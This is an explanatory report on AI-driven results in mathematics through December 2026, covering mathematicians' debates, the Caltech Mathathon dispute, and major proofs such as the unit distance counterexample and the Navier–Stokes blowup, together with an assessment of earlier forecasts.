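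He also compares his own solution of a 2024 Olympiad problem with AlphaProof's. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same once n is large enough. The only solution is a = b = 1. For example, a = 2 and b = 3 fail. When n = 5, the two numbers are 35 and 245, and their greatest common divisor is 35. When n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and their greatest common divisor is 1. The divisor keeps changing as n grows, because 7 divides both numbers when n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but not when n is 6, 12, 18 and so on.

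The 7 in this example is ab + 1. AlphaProof used remainders on division by ab + 1 from the start, and Venkatesh doesn't know why. He worked with remainders on division by a prime number, and only later found that the important primes are those that divide ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 7, then ab + 1 is 15, so AlphaProof's method uses 15, while his uses its prime factors, 3 and 5, separately.

Number theorists can easily translate one solution into the other, but Venkatesh thinks the difference matters. Ordinary school algebra, including division, works with remainders after dividing by a prime, but not always with remainders after dividing by 15. Mathematicians therefore use primes by habit, which saves them time and memory. AlphaProof has different limits and doesn't particularly need this habit. Venkatesh concludes that some mathematical concepts are basic partly because they suit human minds.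 If machines do more of the work, other concepts may replace them.

A single Olympiad solution is weak evidence for that forecast, and current models learn from human writing, so they may keep many human habits. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis better illustrates the loss that Venkatesh fears. The hypothesis uses concepts that people developed over centuries, but when Lean accepted the proof, nobody could explain why the theorem is true.

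At the July panel, Venkatesh saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. He expects that using machines will quickly change what mathematicians find interesting, so he sees little point in asking whether machines can do what mathematicians value now. He also questioned whether proof should define mathematics, and compared his own work to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Vakil agreed, but thinks mathematicians have always valued the story and used proofs and competitions as stand-ins for it.

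Mathematicians can therefore choose deliberately what to hand over. Taelman and Venkatesh (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, call for a discussion that neither idealizes existing practice nor assumes that new technology is desirable. Menon and Venkatesh (2026), in *Mathematical Folklore*, describe a seminar they organized on such questions, including why mathematicians prove things at all. They wanted to allow time for the slower reading and discussion that professional commitments often prevent.

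### The case for joining in

Geordie Williamson addressed these fears in January 2026 in a series of lectures at the world's largest annual mathematics conference, in Washington, D.C. Quanta Magazine reports that attendees made plenty of nervous jokes about becoming obsolete. Williamson, who has worked with AI for years and is excited about it, told the audience that ignorance and fear were the wrong response. But he sees mathematics as a craft people have dedicated their lives to, and he acknowledged that its value might be "greatly diminished".

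AI has given some people a way into mathematics. Wouter van Doorn, an amateur, has gained collaborators through his work with AI on Erdős problems. But he had almost completed a master's degree and already had much of the necessary skill, so his case doesn't remove the worry about training.

Kontorovich hopes for a "golden age" in which people learn new mathematics from AI. His example is OpenAI's answer to the unit distance problem, whose techniques people used about a week later to settle a separate question about sums and products of numbers. He also thinks that AI companies value theorems mainly as marketing and will eventually move on, leaving mathematicians with an excellent tool.

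Sinclair (2026), a mathematician at Purdue University, makes a different defense in *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*. Sinclair argues that people are entitled to play with a question for ten minutes, or to ask a machine about it, without promising a discovery or showing any talent, and that expertise lets professionals guide others but doesn't give them ownership of the subject. This is a good reason not to look down on hobbyists who use chatbots, but it doesn't oblige anyone to referee their results.

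### Organized opposition

Opponents of AI in mathematics want different things. Some don't use it. Chu (2026) calls them "AI vegans" in *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future*, a report on a November panel at MIT. In September, Kakaes quoted others who called for "total opposition to the use of artificial intelligence in mathematics". The largest statements have focused on how companies behave and what mathematics is for.

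Dozens of mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration on 2 June 2026. More than 150 professors backed it, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). They warned governments in particular not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical abilities and objected to the use of mathematics for commercial gain, but acknowledged "new and exciting opportunities". Results within the next six months undercut the warning about AI's abilities, but the concerns about credit and commercial influence became more pressing as the models improved.

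On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, 2026). Another medalist, Tim Gowers, published his reasons for not signing.

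One of the two responses came from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and it may similarly take a "village" of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. The comparison is only partly fair, because the mathematicians who wrote the classification understood their own parts as they wrote them, while those now interpreting the Riemann proof had to start from finished code.

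*Math after AI* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues that mathematics without AI has no viable future as an academic field. Recreational and competitive mathematics can set their own rules, but the post cites chess, which is thriving, as a sign that rejecting AI completely would be unwise even there. It also predicts that teaching will matter as much as ever, because people will need education to keep control of their future as AI becomes more powerful. If so, the effect of chatbots on homework also matters for students who won't become researchers.

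### The Caltech Mathathon

These disagreements intensified over a student event at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In August 2026 Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old student, suggested to Brian Zhao and others that they lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. Kakaes reports that they asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of about $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI soon promised the same.

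The Caltech Mathathon (2026) website announced that a hundred teams would meet from 9 to 11 October to solve open conjectures and build new theories. The teams would then have to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would test whether the teams understood them. The organizers planned to award a second round of prizes after the mathematical community had had time to verify the work.

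Tasmin Chu, a Caltech graduate student, drafted the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which asked the organizers to suspend the event. An early signatory was Peter Scholze, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn. The signatories had five main concerns:

- Undergraduates might not be able to verify what they produced, so other mathematicians would have to.
- The event would give AI companies more financial and social influence over mathematics.
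- Forty hours is too short to understand, solve and explain a research problem.
- The publicity would spread a false picture of research, including the "empirically dubious" claim that AI solves conjectures faster than people.
- Taking part in an event so closely tied to AI companies might damage young mathematicians' reputations.

They also calculated that the credits came to $20,000 per team and saw no reasonable future in which every mathematician gets that much to prove a result. They accused the companies of taking the prestige of new theorems while leaving others to verify and explain them without pay or recognition.

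The organizers had thought about understanding and verification, as their planned defenses and delayed prizes show. But the prizes depended on outside mathematicians checking the work, which was the letter's main complaint. The doubt about speed looked weaker within a month, after OpenAI released its results on 372 problems.

OpenAI withdrew on 10 September, the day after the letter appeared, according to *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造"垃圾数学"* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) based on reporting by Business Insider. Dan Roberts of OpenAI acknowledged that rapid progress in AI was disruptive for mathematics and said the company wanted to talk more with mathematicians. The student organizers replied that they had not meant to cause such a stir and had hoped to keep young people enthusiastic about mathematics at a confusing time. Soon afterward, Anthropic and the organizers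 agreed to part ways.

The companies left just as Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, were getting the organizers and some of the signatories to talk. Tao found less disagreement than early reports had suggested, since everybody involved wanted to move mathematics forward. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, proposed that the teams look for new proofs of old results. The trading firm XTX Markets and the Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, a nonprofit led by Tao, provided funding and logistical help in place of the two AI companies.

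The two sides announced the new format in a joint statement on 28 September. The organizers would publish a list of problems, and the teams would work on them for 40 hours. Some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors. Zhao began collecting long proofs that are hard to understand, including one of more than 250 pages that fills a 1963 issue of a journal.

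The new format addresses most of the letter's objections. A team that simplifies a known proof can't deprive anyone of the chance to prove the theorem first, and a clearer argument for an old theorem is still useful to other mathematicians. The two months with mentors give students time to learn what the model has written and make the event responsible for much of the checking. The format doesn't solve unequal access, because teams still depend on a sponsor for computing.

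About 2,000 mathematicians had signed the letter, by Zhao's count, and another 2,000 people had applied to take part or serve as judges. The organizers moved the event to mid-November, so the teams selected for the second stage have until about mid-January 2027 to finish their papers.

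## What the mathematicians expected, and what had happened by December 2026

According to the line under the feature's headline, mathematicians agree that AI's work in their subject so far is "just the beginning". The phrase does not appear in the article itself. The closest match is a remark by Javier Gómez-Serrano: "This is the beginning of the new way we will do mathematics." He was talking about how mathematicians work, not how much better AI will get.

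The line under the headline turns this into a forecast, and the article gives it some support. Daniel Litt saw no sign that progress was slowing, and Quanta Magazine reported that few observers saw stagnation. But the interviewees agreed on little beyond that:

| Speaker | Forecast | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Ryu | "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries assisted by AI" | one year, or two or three model releases |
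| Terence Tao | mathematics "will look and feel altogether different", with people studying thousands of problems at once | "soon" |
| Terence Tao | current AI systems are "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math" | none |
| Igor Pak | whether π + e is a fraction will stay unknown for centuries, and AI won't "make any dents" | centuries |
| Daniel Litt | AI will produce mathematics that is better than any person's "in many measurable ways" | 20 years |
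| Everyone Kakaes interviewed | AI will not replace mathematicians | none |

Tao's remark about Everest came from a longer comparison between human climbers and AI systems, which he likened to jumping robots. People climb one step at a time but can plan a route to the top of a high mountain. The robots can sometimes jump over a six-foot wall that no person could climb, but they can't plan a long route. Tao said the jumps might reach 10 or 100 feet, but he still thought the robots were far from the highest peaks.

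Litt's figure of 20 years sounds cautious next to the essay he had published in February 2026. He had once expected AI to do research at the highest level around 2040. He had also bet that AI would not be writing papers as good as the best human ones by 2030, and had offered odds of 3:1, which makes sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. In the essay, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet.

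### The unit distance problem

The first big result came on 20 May, when OpenAI disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about pairs of points exactly one unit apart. As OpenAI explains in its announcement, n points in a row give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős improved on counting neighboring points in the grid by counting pairs at a larger distance that occurs very often, then shrinking the whole grid until that distance was 1. At distance √5, a point well inside the grid has eight partners, such as the one two steps across and one step up. At distance √65 it has 16, and at √1105 it has 32.

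The number of partners doubles because 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Suppose we write the point that is a steps across and b steps up as the complex number a + bi. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives two different points at distance √65 from the origin:

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

Each further prime of this kind offers another choice between two factors, but the primes get larger, so each doubling needs a much larger grid. Erdős's grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls toward 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper limit, from 1984, is a multiple of n^(4/3), which did not rule out a counterexample.

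OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and changed the number system. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a number system in which one prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors instead of a single pair. There are such systems with f as large as we like.
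2. Build products from these factors. If each pair offers k + 1 choices, there are (k + 1)^f products.
3. Sort the products into classes. Two products in the same class lead to a number whose length is exactly 1. The number of classes is at most r^(2f), where r is fixed at 510,510, so there are at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f numbers of length 1. A large enough k makes this as big as the proof needs.
4. Turn the number system into points. Each of its numbers has f versions in the plane, and a number with length 1 in one version has length 1 in all of them. Take the numbers that lie within a fixed distance of a center in every version, then plot just one version of each.
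5. Count the pairs. Adding a number of length 1 to a plotted number moves it by one unit, and many of the results are still inside the region. The number of points and the number of pairs both grow like a fixed base to the power f, and the base for the pairs is larger. The exponent therefore stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

The systems must also stay fairly simple as f grows, or there would be too many classes in step 3. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich, already known to number theorists, gives an infinite sequence of such systems.

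An OpenAI model found the proof with little human help. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) names the OpenAI team as Lijie Chen, who used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who verified the result. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the prompt "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

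The proof has also been well checked. The nine mathematicians who produced the shorter version include specialists in the number theory it uses. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes two separate Lean proofs, one of 14,831 lines and one of about 33,000, which both take the same two older theorems as given.

### What people added

The model's argument was more complicated than necessary. It used many primes with two choices for each pair of factors, which meant balancing the number of primes against the complexity of the number systems. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime with many choices would be enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler sequence of number systems.

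People also made the result much stronger. The exponent in the shorter proof is only 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Leaving constant factors aside, it would double the number of pairs only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin tightened every step and raised the exponent to 1.014, which would double the number of pairs at about 2 × 10²¹ points. *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), a blog post dated the day after the announcement, used GPT-5.5 Pro to find better values for Sawin's parameters. It reached 1.0317, which lowers the doubling point to about three billion points.

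### Nine opinions

All nine mathematicians were impressed, though for different reasons. Noga Alon, who had often heard Erdős lecture on the problem, believes everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. On 16 April, three days after the feature appeared, Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems to show that AI had so far solved only the easier ones. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

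Tim Gowers at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned that it had disproved the conjecture, and was relieved. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation.

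Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That hint can be coded as a single bit, but it was far more helpful than that suggests, because almost everyone believed Erdős was right. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short.

Melanie Matchett Wood likewise thinks the nine of them could have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together a month earlier and told them to look for one. Nobody had a reason to. She also points out that the announcement leaves out all the times AI has produced a supposed proof that was wrong, and that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work.

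Sawin's contribution explains why being told to look for a counterexample might not have been enough to find one. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose a different number system, keep it fixed and let the points spread out. Every system then gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that changing the system helps. The bound improves only when the systems keep growing and the region stays the same size. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and had thought of using growing systems, but he found the idea "very scary" because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

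Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that it spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture. It went quickly through a wide range of ideas, then worked out the crucial one methodically. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". He and Wood can both be right, because Wood's claim is about what experts could have done with the right instructions, which the model didn't have.

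Litt considered this the first result produced autonomously by AI that was exciting in itself and not just as a sign of things to come. He noted that well-known problems with short, clever solutions had been rare, and suspected that people were about to find quite a few more.

### Four more results in five months

The next was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. According to the conjecture, every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

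In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, which shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Checking it takes only routine algebra, however, and Fortune reports that others had verified it by the next morning. The result's correctness therefore doesn't depend on how much Alpöge guided the model, although that does affect who deserves credit.

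On 23 August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. A sphere of this dimension has one if we can cover it with patches and label the points of each patch with three complex numbers, so that the labels fit together properly wherever patches overlap. Heinz Hopf raised the question in 1947, and by 1951 mathematicians had ruled out such a structure for the spheres of dimension 4, 8, 10 and above, but not 6.

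This result was much harder to check. Alpöge had used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages, which Mohammed Abouzaid called "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to explain it clearly. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago then wrote a clearer account and did enough of the computations to convince himself. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI proved a version of the statement formally. In September Kakaes reported that mathematicians were becoming confident in the statement but had only begun to work out how the written and formal proofs relate. An influential 1996 paper asserted that no such structure exists, but experts now think that paper is wrong.

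OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed on 8 September. It showed that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly, pushed only by smooth forces, can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million since 2000 for settling whether this could happen.

Much of the route came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built flows out of infinitely many layers that produce the infinite speed only in combination. In their version, the combined force was not smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. AI supplied a way to keep it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

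OpenAI's staff also chose when to start and which equations to try first. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company began on 1 September, after hearing rumors that two of the Clay Institute's problems had been solved. About 100 AI agents first spent some 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Gómez-Serrano had recommended this order before the result, in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*, calling the Euler equations "the natural path" to Navier–Stokes.

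About 10,000 agents then worked on the full problem for 88 hours, which amounts to roughly a century of agent time if all of them ran throughout. Quanta Magazine reports that they exchanged almost five million messages and that the work cost several million dollars. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, also using AI, had reached the Euler result first, as OpenAI acknowledges. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents may have had access to work the two had done with its models. The parties gave different accounts, so it was not clear in September how independently OpenAI's agents had worked.

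The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. A spreading wave may pile up very high at one instant, but the conjecture holds that such peaks are milder when averaged over time. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that the company's models found a proof on 18 October. They had a Lean version the next day, and the company published both on 26 October.

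The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, because local smoothing implies it in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how much room a needle needs to point in every direction. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal in July in large part for proving the three-dimensional case with Joshua Zahl. Kakaes noted that OpenAI's release of 6 October included a manuscript on the four-dimensional case.

### Which forecasts held up

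Ryu's forecast has come true. He expected discoveries "assisted by AI" within a year or two or three model releases, and the unit distance result came within weeks of publication. If anything, "assisted" was too modest, because the model found that proof without any mathematical help.

Tao's remark about the Everests is out of date. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in November, were both on mathematicians' own short list of their hardest questions. His other forecast was very close to what happened, as OpenAI's October release came from a run on about 4,000 problems. Whether mathematics now looks and feels "altogether different" is too vague to judge, and probably depends on the field. Litt wrote in May that AI had so far had minimal effect on his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, though he didn't expect that to last.

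Litt's 20-year forecast runs until 2046. He said he would be shocked if it failed, and nothing since April makes failure more likely. "In many measurable ways" is also a fairly low bar, since AI is already faster than any person at producing proofs. His bet is a stricter test because it requires the AI to cost about as much as a human expert. Gowers's verdict suggests that the unit distance proof was good enough for a top journal. The Navier–Stokes proof was far more important, but at several million dollars a week, the AI cost far more than a human expert.

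The forecast that AI won't replace mathematicians had no time limit, and nobody defined replacement. If it means that no work is left for people, the forecast has clearly held, since people explained, improved and extended most of these results. The forecast looks much weaker if replacement means that people can no longer compete at solving well-known problems. Gowers thought in May that this was probably already the case, even if AI were to improve no further.

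### Is π + e a fraction?

No proof about π + e seems to have appeared by early December, but Pak's forecast is still hard to judge. Mathematicians know that π + e and πe can't both be fractions. If they were, π and e would be the two solutions of x² − (π + e)x + πe = 0, an equation with fractions as coefficients, and mathematicians have long known that neither number solves any such equation. At least one of π + e and πe is therefore irrational, but this argument doesn't show which.

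A proof of Schanuel's conjecture, a much more general statement, would settle the matter. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), a paper from October, still treats the conjecture as unproved. But papers can be out of date. *A Diophantine generalization of Fourier's irrationality trick* (2026), from the same month, describes the irrationality of ζ(5) as an open question, although a proof had been online since September.

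ζ(5) is the sum 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + …, and for decades it was one of the best-known numbers that nobody could prove irrational. Fauzan posted a proof on 17 September, and *A new upper bound for the irrationality exponent of ζ(5)* (2026) reports that a Lean version exists. OpenAI proved that Catalan's constant, 1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − 1/7² + …, is irrational by a related method. GPT-6 Astra then produced the whole initial proof for *Many more odd zeta values are irrational* (2026), which builds on Fauzan's method. So AI has made large dents in the subject, though not in Pak's example.

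Most irrationality proofs need a sequence of fractions that approximate the number unusually well. If the number equals p/q, any other fraction a/b differs from it by at least 1/(bq), so the error multiplied by b is at least 1/q. If we can find fractions that bring this product as close to zero as we like without reaching it, the number must be irrational.

There are such fractions for e and for π, but adding them spoils the effect:

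| Number | Fraction | Error × denominator |
|---|---|---|
| e | 193/71 | 0.002 |
| π | 355/113 | 0.00003 |
| π + e | 47,014/8,023 | 0.23 |

The denominators multiply, while the error of the sum is about as large as the worse of the two. A proof would need fractions made for the sum itself, and nobody knows how to construct them.

Mathematicians do know that some other sums are irrational. *New Directions in Irrationality* (Leibtag, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) proves that ζ(3) + ζ(4) is irrational, as is every other combination of the two with rational coefficients, unless both coefficients are zero. Since ζ(4) is π⁴/90, the two constants look very different, but the proof works because one construction produces good approximations to both at once. Leibtag and colleagues used no LLM. While they were writing their paper, a mathematician named Lai published a proof of the same result and acknowledged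 that an LLM had generated it.

No comparable construction is known for π and e together, so Pak may be right that this is a different kind of problem. His forecast that it will remain unsolved for centuries could still be right, but he based it partly on AI being unable to help, and that reason is much weaker than it was in April.

### Short leaps and long plans

Tao claimed in his comparison that AI could not get near the highest peaks and could not plan a long route. The results since April refute the first claim, but not necessarily the second.

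Four of the five results above are constructions, in which the task was to find an object with certain properties. *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes Gowers as observing in August that the most notable results proved by LLMs tended to be examples or counterexamples. A model has an advantage on such problems because it can try hundreds of unlikely approaches. In the unit distance problem, Sawin explained, the obvious path brings no gain until the last step, so someone looking for steady progress would give up on it. Local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis don't fit this pattern. Local smoothing, for example, is a general statement about all waves, so no single object can prove it.

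In some of the hardest cases, though, people had planned much of the approach. Martínez-Zoroa began developing the layered flows in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, and OpenAI's agents took less than four days to finish what he and Córdoba had started. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude toward the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The unit distance proof was found without such guidance, but it needed no new theory.

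The agents must have done some planning, since 10,000 of them could hardly have produced a single proof without dividing up the work. Tsimerman suggests that AI's advantage may be stamina as much as breadth, because a model can keep going through difficult calculations that overwhelm a person. Planning and stamina go beyond jumping over a wall. But none of these cases shows an AI system choosing a distant goal, developing a theory over several years to reach it, and knowing which partial results are worth having on the way. So Tao's distinction still holds in a narrower form, between solving a problem that people have posed and building a research program. Gowers doubts that even this will last, and guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, making definitions and asking good questions.

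Tao's concerns have shifted from what AI can't do to what mathematicians will do with its output. The Decoder reports his warning that proofs, once scarce, could arrive faster than people can review them. He expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for. In 2023, when he was still fairly skeptical of the technology, he predicted that AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research by 2026, and that forecast has held up better than the one about mountains.
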